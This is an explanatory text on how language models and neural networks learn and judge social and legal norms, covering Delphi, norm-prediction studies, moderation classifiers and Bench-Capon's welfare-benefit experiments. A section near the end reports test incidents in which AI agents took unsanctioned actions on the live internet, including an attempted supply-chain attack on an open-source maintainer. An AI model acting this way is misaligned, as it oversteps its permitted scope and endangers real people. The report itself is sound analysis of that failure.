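The language models behind Ren and colleagues' café agents were probably trained on text about smoking bans before any agent proposed one. People often write about norms, in rulebooks, advice columns, complaints, apologies and novels. A network trained on this writing can learn which acts people approve of without watching anyone or being punished.

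### How text carries approval

A language model predicts the next word (or token, which may be a piece of a word) from the words before it. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. Suppose a passage begins "She answered her phone in the reading room, and the man opposite". In most stories, "glared" is more likely to come next than "applauded". If she answers it in a bar, the man probably doesn't react. A model can predict such passages well only if its weights somehow reflect how people respond to phone calls in different places, even though nobody has labelled any of the calls as a violation.

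Prohibitions are hard to detect from compliance alone, but text is also a good source on them because people write them down and complain when others break them. However, text overrepresents violations, since writers mention the guest who shouted at a funeral and leave out the others who spoke quietly. A model trained only to continue text will also imitate whatever kind of writer the prompt suggests, so it may express a villain's opinions when completing a villain's speech.

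Further training on labelled judgements turns this diffuse knowledge into answers. The developer collects pairs, each consisting of a situation s and a judgement j that somebody wrote about it. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, give the quantity that such training would typically minimise:

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here p(jₙ | sₙ) is the probability the model assigns to the judgement the person wrote, and the sum runs over all the pairs. If the person wrote "it's rude" and the model gave that answer a probability of 0.2, the pair adds about 1.61 to the total. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the pair adds about 0.22.

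When people disagree, the total training loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match the proportions of their answers. If seven people in ten call an act rude and three call it fine, the ideal model gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which describe the group well. But a program that prints only the most probable answer will reply "it's rude", which no longer shows that three in ten disagreed.

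### Delphi and its textbook

The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which takes a description of an act in ordinary English and returns a short verdict. The Allen Institute for AI put a public demonstration online in October 2021, and visitors have asked it more than four million questions. The fullest account is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

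Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements come from crowdworkers (people paid to do short online tasks), mostly educated white Americans. In the largest source, workers read situations from places such as the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and the advice column Dear Abby, and wrote rules of thumb about them. One rule is that it's rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

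The figure of 1.7 million overstates how much human judgement went into the data. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the article, reports 292,000 of these rules of thumb. The researchers expanded them into about 1.45 million training items by turning statements into questions, adding context and reversing verdicts.

Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Training on common-sense questions turned T5 into UNICORN, and training on the Norm Bank turned UNICORN into Delphi. The common-sense training is useful because moral verdicts often depend on physical facts. For example, to judge whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch a coin to an electric socket, a model needs information about live wires.

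Delphi's answers agreed with crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time on situations it had not trained on. Without examples in their prompts, GPT-4 agreed 79.5 per cent of the time and the older GPT-3 60.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that developers need to teach models morality explicitly. But GPT-3's agreement rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included up to 30 sample judgements, which is far too few to teach a model morality. Much of the original gap between GPT-3 and Delphi probably arose because GPT-3 had not been shown what kind of answer was expected.

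Delphi scored 86.9 per cent on an automatic test after training on about 1,400 items, a thousandth of the full set. Training on the full set of nearly 1.4 million items raised the score to 93.2 per cent. This also suggests that most of the relevant knowledge was in the network before it received any labelled judgements, and that the labels made that knowledge easier to extract and more precise.

The kind of example mattered as well as the number. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of Delphi only on bare acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture was one-seventh the size but gave higher accuracy, 89.7 against 87.1 per cent. Exceptions depend on context, and Delphi handles many of them. It labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child"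 wrong. In 259 situations that Jiang and colleagues wrote to test this ability, adding context to a simple act always shifted Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and by the same amount in 74.5 per cent of cases.

### Where Delphi goes wrong

Delphi's verdict on "performing genocide if it creates jobs" was "okay". It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated killing a bear or a cute bear as wrong, but its verdict changed for an ugly bear. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation, reported that Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but rejected spending $15 billion as wasteful. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days of the launch.

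The genocide example suggests that words which usually accompany good deeds can make a verdict more favourable, whatever the deed. The drumming example has a more general cause. Delphi computes each answer separately, and nothing in it requires the answers to be consistent. A drummer could at least learn and object to a written rule that set a quiet hour starting at 12:30, but Delphi has no such rule, and rewording the question might move the boundary.

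Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for social bias. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. The disagreement rate was 1.3 per cent overall, but about 6 per cent for groups such as the poor, the homeless and the rich. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent.

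The effect of that one word makes the test harder to interpret, because a reader can take "poor people have the right to own property" as a description of the world that may be false in some places. Some of the 1.3 per cent of disagreements could therefore reflect pessimism rather than prejudice, though a few groups, including homeless people and North Koreans, still fared worse with "should". To reduce the errors, the researchers selected about 78,000 questions from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid people to correct the answers. Further training on these corrections roughly halved the rate of disagreement on the original wording, to 0.7 per cent.

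### Does an average judgement tell anyone what to do?

Talat and colleagues object to training models to make moral judgements at all, and say better accuracy would not help. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, meaning it reports what people believe about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral judgement is inherently prescriptive because it ranks some actions above others, so the answer "it's wrong" judges the act even if the model's developers say they intended only to describe people's beliefs.

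The first version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), points out that in some tables of Delphi's output, the Delphi researchers bolded the answers that three of them considered approximately correct. If Delphi only describes public opinion, an answer is correct when it matches public opinion, and the researchers' own moral views are irrelevant.

Second, Talat and colleagues argue that it is a category error to average moral judgements as if they were guesses at the weight of an ox. A crowd's average guess can be remarkably accurate because the ox has a weight. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some areas the majority holds it, so a model that learned from a representative sample there could reproduce it as a moral verdict. Views on slavery and homosexuality changed because people argued against the majority of their time. When a model presents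 the average as the answer, people who disagree have nobody to argue with. It is also unclear who is responsible for the verdict, since no single crowdworker holds the views that the model combines.

Jiang and colleagues respond by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the dominant answers by country. Nobody supposes that the social scientists who run the survey endorse those answers. On this view, treating Delphi's output as binding would require a further argument, which its makers do not offer. They also reject the claim that conflicting judgements make the training data useless for ethics, since moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. The philosopher John Rawls, whose 1951 proposal for collecting people's judgements inspired Delphi, later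 argued that general principles of justice should also be used to correct those judgements.

The comparison with a survey fits Delphi's training data better than the finished system. A survey reports who was asked and how many disagreed, whereas Delphi answers "it's wrong" without either. Jiang and colleagues also report uses in which Delphi's verdicts determine what another program does, rather than describe people's opinions to a reader. They used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers have used it to steer game-playing agents away from harmful acts.

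The ox is a better analogy for norms, as opposed to morality, than Talat and colleagues allow. Whether a community disapproves of loud phone calls is a fact about the community, and collecting its members' judgements is a sensible way to find out. Their objection applies when someone uses the result to answer the separate question of whether the community ought to disapprove. The Norm Bank makes this easy to do because it mixes different kinds of "should". Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice, and gives a negative judgement of cleaning a toilet with a national flag, which is closer to politics.

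### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

A researcher can avoid much of this dispute by telling the model whose judgement to predict. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 acts, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. By coincidence, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

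The researchers then asked four language models to estimate the average American rating of each scenario. They asked each model every question five times and averaged the answers. To compare a model with a person, they measured how far each one's ratings were from the group average.

| Model | Average error in points | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded |
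|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

These are impressive results for systems that learned mainly from text. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation between scenarios, and GPT-5's accounted for 91 per cent, even though GPT-5's average error was larger. This can happen when a model ranks the scenarios well but places them at the wrong points on the scale.

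The comparison with people is less fair than the title suggests, because the models had to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own opinions. Someone who hates phone calls on a bus will rate them low even if she knows that most people tolerate them, and the method counts this as an error. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of what society thinks. This is partly true, but people also differ in what they can tolerate. Averaging five answers also reduces a model's random variation, an advantage the participants did not have. A better test would ask people to predict the average too, as the researchers suggest for future work.

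An average also doesn't distinguish indifference from conflict. If half a community rates an act 9 and the other half rates it 0, the average is 4.5, the same as if everyone were indifferent. An agent that relied on the average would conclude that everyone found the act mildly acceptable, and by doing it would offend the half who rated it 0.

### The same mistakes in different models

The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between pairs of models' errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated mumbling at the movies between 1 and 2, whereas people rated it 4.0, perhaps because mumbling is the most considerate way to speak in a cinema. All four also overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss there. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books show the romance of such kisses but not the annoyance of people sitting nearby.

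They interpret the shared errors as a possible limit on what a system can learn from text without experience. Their best example is reading in church. People rated it about 6.4, probably because they pictured hymns and scripture, while GPT-4.5 gave it 2.7, a rating that would better fit reading a novel. But GPT-5 erred in the other direction and rated it about 8. GPT-4.5's largest error, on waving to a friend in one's own room, was also nearly absent in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since some models trained on text avoid these mistakes, they cannot be evidence of a limit on what can be learned from text.

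Part of the correlation also comes from chance error in the human averages. The researchers compared every model with the same averages, which come from a limited number of ratings, so when an average happens to be too high, all four models appear to be too low. On a rough calculation from the published error margins, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.1. The rest probably reflects similar training text. Whatever its source, the correlation means that a developer cannot rely on three other models to catch a model's mistakes about norms, because they may well agree with it.

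### Norms outside the United States

Strimling and colleagues used only American participants and named the United States in their prompt, so the scores apply only to that country. They expect the models might do worse in culturally distant societies, because everyday norms vary a good deal between countries.

Delphi's answers about other countries give some reason to agree. It described greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, although nobody had trained it specifically on either country's customs. It must have learned the distinction from ordinary text. But it also described the kiss as "okay" in Qatar, which Jiang and colleagues consider false, and it described eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although people there regard it as unclean.

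The last mistake is typical of a system that has learned a default but not the exception. Most of its text and nearly all its labelled judgements come from places where it does not matter which hand holds the food. When the name of a country has too little influence on the prediction, the model gives the American answer. A user who does not know the local norm cannot tell this answer from a correct one, because the model phrases both the same way. Jiang and colleagues also note that Delphi's judgements agree less well with those of people in some non-English-speaking countries.

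### Finding violations in wikis and forums

Online communities provide a more demanding test, because their norms are local and their moderators leave records of what they enforce. In *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities*, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2021) trained a classifier on Wikipedia edits to detect vandalism, which the site prohibits. They used logistic model trees, which sort cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, then apply a weighted sum to the cases in each group, much like the one-unit network for the library's leaving rule. Because each weight belongs to a named feature, the program can show the editor which features counted against the edit, which is useful in a community whose members interpret the same norm differently.

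Reddit has thousands of communities with their own rules. For *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) searched for replies in which a moderator cited a rule to explain a removal, then recovered the removed comments from an archive. They obtained 20,137 removed comments and matched them with 31,875 that moderators had left alone, mostly from the same discussions. Violations therefore make up 39 per cent of the data, far more than on a live forum.

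Park and colleagues sorted the rules into nine types, including incivility, spam, wrong format and off-topic posts. For each type, they trained a classifier based on BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that broke a rule) with recall (the share of rule-breaking comments that the classifier flagged). The best version reached 78.64 out of 100, about 50 per cent higher than methods that ignore context.

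Those other methods mostly detect abuse. A widely used toxicity score missed 42 per cent of the violations, and a classifier that Park and colleagues had trained only on incivility and hate speech missed 34 per cent. Only 55 per cent of the removed comments had broken rules against incivility or hate speech. The rest were objectionable because of where they appeared. For example, a polite link to a shop can break the rules in one community but be fine in another that exists to share such links.

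Putting the community's name before the comment improved the results for every type of rule. In one example, a user of a forum about the game World of Warcraft called someone a "stupid idiot". A classifier given only the comment labelled it harassment. Given the forum's name as well, it chose incivility, the rule the moderator had cited. None of the forum's eight rules was specifically about harassment, which the classifier had apparently learned from earlier removals. This is useful, but it concerns how a community categorizes violations more than what its members find unacceptable.

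In a second design, the classifier receives a rule and a comment and decides whether the comment breaks that rule. The training set included removed comments paired with the wrong rule, such as a comment containing a referral code paired with the rule "No politics", so that the classifier could not succeed just by spotting bad comments. In principle, a moderator could give the classifier a new rule without retraining it.

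All these classifiers learn from enforcement, like Savarimuthu's observers in the restaurant. Park and colleagues found that most rules are never enforced, so there are no removed comments to learn them from. Their examples of acceptable comments also include some violations that moderators missed, so training penalises the classifier for flagging them.

### Conflicting norms in contracts

A contract may require a supplier to deliver by Friday but elsewhere permit delivery on the following Monday. The two clauses conflict even if no one has violated either, because an obligation to do something rules out permission not to do it. A symbolic reasoner could find the conflict once somebody had translated the contract into logic. João Paulo Aires and Felipe Meneguzzi tried to avoid that translation. Their approach uses a classifier to pick out the sentences that state norms, then a neural network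 trained on labelled pairs of norms to identify which pairs conflict.

Comparing norms in pairs produces far more pairs that don't conflict than pairs that do. Suppose a contract has 100 norms, and five of the 4,950 pairs conflict. A network that catches all five and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the others classifies about 98 per cent of the pairs correctly, but it sends a lawyer about 104 warnings, of which 99 are false. The network may still be worthwhile, since reading 104 pairs takes much less time than checking 4,950. But accuracy on a balanced set of examples is a poor guide to how useful it would be on a real contract.

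### Language models as witnesses

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a general language model could detect norm violations without special training. The study used 80 generated short stories about a family of four, each a list of 6 to 30 events such as "Emily entered the sunroom" and "Phone rang". Every prompt contained a story and ten household norms. One norm required people to keep most fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator, and another required the person nearest the phone to answer it. Three people judged each story, and their majority verdict was used as the correct answer.

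ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority in 86 per cent of cases, Mixtral in 81 per cent and Llama 2 in 58 per cent. ChatGPT-4 missed 51 per cent of the violations and raised a false alarm in 4 per cent of the other cases, which, given its overall accuracy, implies that about a fifth of the cases were violations. A program that always answered "no violation" without reading the stories would therefore have scored about 79 per cent. Mixtral scored only slightly higher than this, and Llama 2, which missed 81 per cent of the violations, scored much lower. ChatGPT-4's answers were more informative, since about three-quarters of the violations it reported were correct.

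All three models did better on prohibitions than on obligations. He and colleagues suggest that people state prohibitions more often, so the training text contains more of them. Savarimuthu's observers had trouble with obligations because the violation is usually something that did not happen, and the same difficulty may apply here. In the story that He and colleagues print, for example, the phone rings twice and nobody answers. He and colleagues had to add an instruction that anything the story did not mention had not occurred, which is the same convention as the "not known that" condition in Boella's networks.

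Some of ChatGPT-4's misses may have been reasonable. It often answered that it could not determine whether someone had broken a norm, and He and colleagues counted these answers as "no violation" because the human majority never chose "cannot determine". But the prompt included no plan of the house, so once the family left the living room, a careful reader might not know who was nearest the phone. The human judges seem to have filled such gaps with assumptions they mostly shared.

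The three models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. In Li and colleagues' 2026 norm-learning game, GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed a norm once the researchers had stated it, but following a norm is a different task from noticing when someone else breaks it. The arithmetic still applies to newer models. Violations are rare in most settings, so a detector can miss half of them and still have high accuracy.

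### Judging an act and carrying it out

In all these tests, the model judged other people's actions. A language model that works as an agent, choosing actions and carrying them out through software, also has to apply norms to its own actions. A model that judges other people's conduct well may still fail to do this.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they were capable of. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. The institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, records 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges.

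The most serious case involved Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. It tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that the target uses. It created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

The technical report left it uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people. The model might have had the right norm but been mistaken about the facts, or it may have recognised that they were real and still carried out an act that it would have called harmful if asked. AISI's October 2026 analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why the model pursued the attack. A month earlier, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more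 often than the company's previous models, so the problem is not confined to one developer.

A model could judge an act correctly and still carry it out, because the two abilities come partly from different kinds of training. When a model answers a question about harm, it draws on what people have written and how they rated earlier answers. Agent training also rewards completing tasks, much as the delivery robot gained points by crossing the lawn. The resulting tendency to finish tasks can outweigh a judgement that the model was not asked to make.

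Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and found two recurring problems. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were recklessly willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. A model that condemns attacks on real people could still carry one out, either because it mistakes the target for a simulation, which is consistent with its judgement, or because it is reckless and acts despite knowing the facts.

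Asking a model whether an attack on a real person's project would be harmful is a poor test for either problem, because the question states the facts that the model might otherwise misread and includes no task for the model to finish.

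## Does a trained network learn the rule or only the right answers?

A system that has learned only part of a norm can still pass a test if the missing part rarely affects the answer. The tests on forums, family stories and everyday manners could not rule this out, because nobody has a complete list of the conditions people apply in those settings. To detect the problem, researchers need a norm whose conditions are all known, and cases in which each condition affects the answer. Researchers in AI and law have run such experiments since 1993. They call the conditions that justify a decision its rationale, and ask whether a network that reaches the right decisions has also learned the right rationale.

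### An invented welfare benefit

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. He wanted to know whether a network could learn to decide claims from past decisions alone, and whether its rationale would be acceptable. A real area of law would have been a poor test, because if nobody fully understands the law, nobody can say whether the network has understood it. A claimant qualifies for the invented benefit only by meeting all six conditions:

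1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

The last condition makes little sense as policy, but it is a good test. Living far away counts against a claimant in one situation and in favour in the other, so a single unit cannot represent the condition. The same is true of the ringing phone during the charity phone-in.

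Twelve inputs described these facts, and another 52 held random numbers unrelated to the benefit. The training set had 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. For each condition, a program generated 200 ineligible cases that failed it and filled in their other facts at random. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers, then tested them on 2,000 new cases from the same program. The networks' accuracy was 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent, respectively.

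He then tested one condition at a time. To test the age condition, he gave the networks men and women who met the other five conditions and whose ages ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved claimants of almost any age, including children. Age had some effect on the decisions of the network with three layers, which had the lowest score on the ordinary test, but it approved people who were far too young, and its age cutoffs for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. All three networks approved claimants regardless of their distance from the hospital.

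### How four conditions can pass for six

Bench-Capon explained the high scores with simple arithmetic. Suppose a network checks only whether the claimant is the patient's spouse and ignores the other conditions. It correctly refuses the 200 cases that the program generated to fail this condition. The other 1,000 ineligible cases have random answers to the spouse question, so the network also refuses about 500 of them, but for the wrong reason.

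If the network knows *k* conditions, it wrongly approves a case designed to fail one of the others only when the case happens to meet all *k*. If each condition has a one-half chance of being met, the probability of this is (1/2)ᵏ. The network also approves all 1,200 eligible cases, which gives these totals:

| Conditions known | Refused by design | Refused by luck | Correct out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
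| 1 | 200 | 500 | 1,900 (79.2%) |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 2,200 (91.7%) |
| 3 | 600 | 525 | 2,325 (96.9%) |
| 4 | 800 | 375 | 2,375 (99.0%) |

A network that has learned four of the six conditions therefore makes only 25 mistakes and scores very close to the real networks.

The assumption of one half is cautious. If the five contribution answers are random, only 6 of the 32 possible combinations include at least four payments. If capital is a random amount up to £10,000, about three claimants in ten are under the limit. With such random facts, a network that applied conditions 2 to 5 and ignored age and distance would make about six mistakes in 2,400 cases, a score of 99.8 per cent. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, and learning the two remaining conditions, which are also the most complicated, would reduce it very little.

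To check his explanation, Bench-Capon generated a test set in which each ineligible case failed exactly one condition. The networks' scores fell to 72.25, 76.67 and 74.33 per cent. He took this as support, but the scores are lower than his explanation predicts. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would refuse two-thirds of the ineligible cases, and so score 83.3 per cent. The networks must also have made mistakes about conditions they seemed to have learned. The ordinary test had hidden these mistakes too, because most ineligible cases failed several conditions and a network had to detect only one of them to refuse the case.

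### Changing the training cases

Bench-Capon retrained the networks on a set in which each ineligible case failed only one condition. The network with three hidden layers never scored much above 80 per cent. The other two scored about 98 per cent on single-failure cases and about 99 per cent on ordinary ones. Their outputs now depended on age and distance, but not exactly as the rule required. In the graphs he published, women qualified at 45 and men at 50, both 15 years too early, and at 40 miles the network approved visitors to both in-patients and out-patients.

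The ordinary scores had barely changed, although the networks were now using a much better rationale. Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. They also tried larger training sets and measured accuracy on separate tests of the age and distance conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from networks with one hidden layer, averaged over 50 runs.

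| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

The first row confirms the original result. Half the claimants in the distance test are eligible, so a network that approves everybody scores 50 per cent. In the age test, 57.5 per cent of claimants are ineligible, so refusing everybody would have scored higher than the network's 52 per cent.

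The kind of training case mattered more than the number. Training on about twenty times as many ordinary cases raised the score on the age test from 52 to 60 per cent, whereas training on the same number of single-failure cases raised it to 86 per cent but lowered the score on the ordinary test by nearly three points. A developer who had only the ordinary test would have chosen the network that ignored age and distance. With 50,000 cases, the network with the worse rationale still scored slightly higher on the ordinary test.

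Steging and colleagues tested whether these networks were too small to learn the two conditions. They trained networks of the same depth on 50,000 ordinary cases of a simpler benefit that had only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant inputs. These networks scored about 98 per cent or better on every test, so they could learn both conditions when no easier conditions accounted for most of the refusals. Removing the irrelevant inputs may also have helped, although Bench-Capon had found that they made little difference.

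Whether a network trained on real decisions would have the same fault depends on who applies for benefits. Bench-Capon suggested that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so those who are refused might usually fail only one or two conditions, as in his second training set. But this assumes that claimants know the conditions, and he warned against relying on it. Similarly, if most comments that moderators remove for advertising are also rude, a classifier trained on their decisions can learn to detect rudeness and still appear to have learned the rule against advertising.

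### Dutch law on compensation

Steging and colleagues then turned to a real norm, from the part of the Dutch civil code that determines when somebody must pay for damage. There must be damage, and the person's act must have caused it. The act must be unlawful, with an exception for justified acts. It must also be imputable to the person, either because they were at fault or because they are answerable for it under the law or common opinion. There is no duty to pay if the violated norm was not meant to protect against this kind of damage.

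Steging and colleagues' version of the law uses ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to pay applies in only 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, with many repeats, scored 100 per cent or very nearly, but Steging and colleagues point out that anyone who has all the cases could use a lookup table instead. The harder task was to learn from 500 cases, which covered about 35 per cent of the possible ones. Networks trained on this smaller set scored between 98 and 99 per cent on an ordinary test with equal numbers of each verdict, and about 97 per cent or better on all 1,024 cases.

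The test for imputability consisted of 128 cases that met every other condition. The act was imputable in all but 16 of them, so a program that always imposed the duty would score 87.5 per cent. The networks scored between 91 and 94 per cent, but they could still have made many mistakes on those 16 cases. According to Steging and colleagues, the networks with three hidden layers wrongly imposed the duty in 87.5 per cent of the 16. The reported accuracy figures imply a lower rate, between about 45 and 70 per cent depending on the number of layers. Even on the lower estimate, the networks had learned this condition badly.

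The numbers of training cases probably explain why. Half of the 500 cases involved no duty, and the program drew these from the 912 possible cases of that kind. Only 16 of the 912 fail on imputability alone, so imputability decided the outcome in only about four cases in a typical training set. Unlawfulness, which is equally important in the statute, decided the outcome in about 15. The accuracy figures suggest that the networks wrongly imposed the duty for only about 13 to 22 per cent of lawful acts.

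### What the rule learners missed

Programs that produce written rules also missed some of the welfare benefit's conditions. *An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain* (Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng, 2000) applied association rule mining, the technique that Savarimuthu's observers used, to 1,200 cases. The program found that being under 60 always led to refusal, as did living far from a hospital where the patient was an in-patient. It did not find that people who aren't the patient's spouse should be refused, because it could link a verdict only to the presence of a fact, not to its absence.

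The written rules made one error easy to trace. Bench-Capon and his co-workers had deliberately put men of exactly 65, who qualify, in the same age band as younger men, who don't. The program produced a rule that refused certain men in that band and was correct for 10 of the 13 cases it covered. The three exceptions were all men of exactly 65, so anyone who looked them up could work out the true threshold.

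*Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (Johnston and Governatori, 2003) describes a program that learns defeasible rules, in which a stronger rule overrides a weaker one. The program starts with no rules and repeatedly adds the one that corrects the most cases, until no addition helps. On the benefit data it reached 99.8 per cent accuracy with a default rule and five exceptions. The default grants the benefit, and the exceptions deny it if the claimant is not the spouse, is absent, is under 60, has too much capital, or has a certain combination of distance and patient status.

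The rules omit contributions, make no distinction between men and women, and cover only one of the two ways to fail the distance condition. On single-failure cases the program scored 82 per cent, not much better than Bench-Capon's first networks. The distance rule also appears to be reversed, because it refuses people who live near an in-patient. This is probably a labelling error, since a program that refused them would turn away a large share of eligible claimants and could not score 99.8 per cent. A reader who knows the benefit's conditions can quickly find all these problems in the rules, whereas Bench-Capon had to construct special test cases to find the gaps in his networks.

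The two kinds of learner had trouble with different conditions. "At least four of five" is easy for a network, because one unit can add the five inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Johnston and Governatori's rule format has no way to count, so it needs a separate rule for each combination of four contributions, and each of these rules corrects few cases. The conditions a system misses therefore depend on both the data and what its format can easily express.

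A third method uses help from an expert. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues' survey of work on the two legal problems, describes how Martin Možina and colleagues applied argument-based machine learning to the benefit in 2005. Their program learned rules from the cases, and an expert explained some of the cases it got wrong. The program then had to take these explanations into account when it learned again. The condition on contributions was the hardest at first, but after six explanations the program's rules were very accurate, with only a distance slightly wrong. The method also worked well when the researchers gave some training cases the wrong verdict.

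These comparisons favour the rule learners in one respect. Before the first two programs could run, their developers had to convert ages, distances and amounts of money into yes-or-no facts, and they used their knowledge of the benefit to choose the thresholds, which the networks had to find themselves. Bench-Capon and his co-workers acknowledged that the network needed less preparation and was more accurate.

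Checking readable rules still requires knowing the norm. An official who had never heard of the contributions condition could read Johnston and Governatori's list and find nothing wrong with it. But she could show the list to someone who knew the condition, or a claimant could object to it, and neither would need technical training.

### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues turned Bench-Capon's approach into a general method. The developer first checks that the system is accurate enough to be worth examining. An expert then chooses a condition and designs cases in which only that condition determines the verdict, like the pensioners who differed only in age and sex. If the system does badly on these cases, the developer can add similar ones to the training set. Steging and colleagues compare the method to unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately.

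The method works for any system that gives verdicts, because the tester doesn't need to see inside it. In the related paper *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) also applied SHAP and LIME, two techniques for estimating how much each input affected an output.

The main weakness of this kind of testing is that somebody has to know the norm already. Bench-Capon noticed the missing age condition because he had written it. If he had been trying to discover an unknown rule from the network, the four conditions it had learned best would have looked like the whole rule. Where learning is most attractive, such as for the unwritten customs of a forum, nobody can write a complete set of tests. An expert who knows some of the conditions can test those, but a good result doesn't show whether the network has learned the others.

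The tests can also miss conditions the system has added to the rule. Suppose a network had learned to refuse claimants from a certain town because few of them qualified in the past. It would pass the age and distance tests if none of the test claimants lived there. To find such a condition, a tester has to suspect it or vary the irrelevant facts as well as the relevant ones.

Training a network to decide claims for the invented welfare benefit has no practical use in itself, since the whole norm is known and a short program could decide every claim correctly. The experiments matter because they show what can go wrong when people use networks where they know only part of the norm. The same method can also check a system that somebody else has built. An agency that buys a system for assessing claims can test it against the conditions in the statute, even if the seller will not explain how it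 works.

Real legal data are messier than these examples. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied the method to small sets of cases with missing facts and contradictory decisions. They generated the cases from legal experts' model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (the right to a fair trial). Redesigned training sets could still improve the systems' accuracy and rationale. This is encouraging, but the researchers had the experts' model to test against.

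### Puzzles about lying witnesses

With language models, a tester can state the norm in the prompt and check whether the model applies all of it. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) does this with puzzles about witnesses. The rule in the prompt is a default with an exception: believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, the model should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie then says Bob is lying, the model should believe Alice again. Each further witness can cancel the previous exception in the same way.

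A program generated the puzzles from 474 names and 90 statements, so the models could not have memorised the answers. In the simplest version, each witness accuses the one before, and the right answer is "yes" whenever the number of witnesses is odd. Steging and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on chains of up to 25 witnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 77 per cent right and GPT-4o got 72 per cent.

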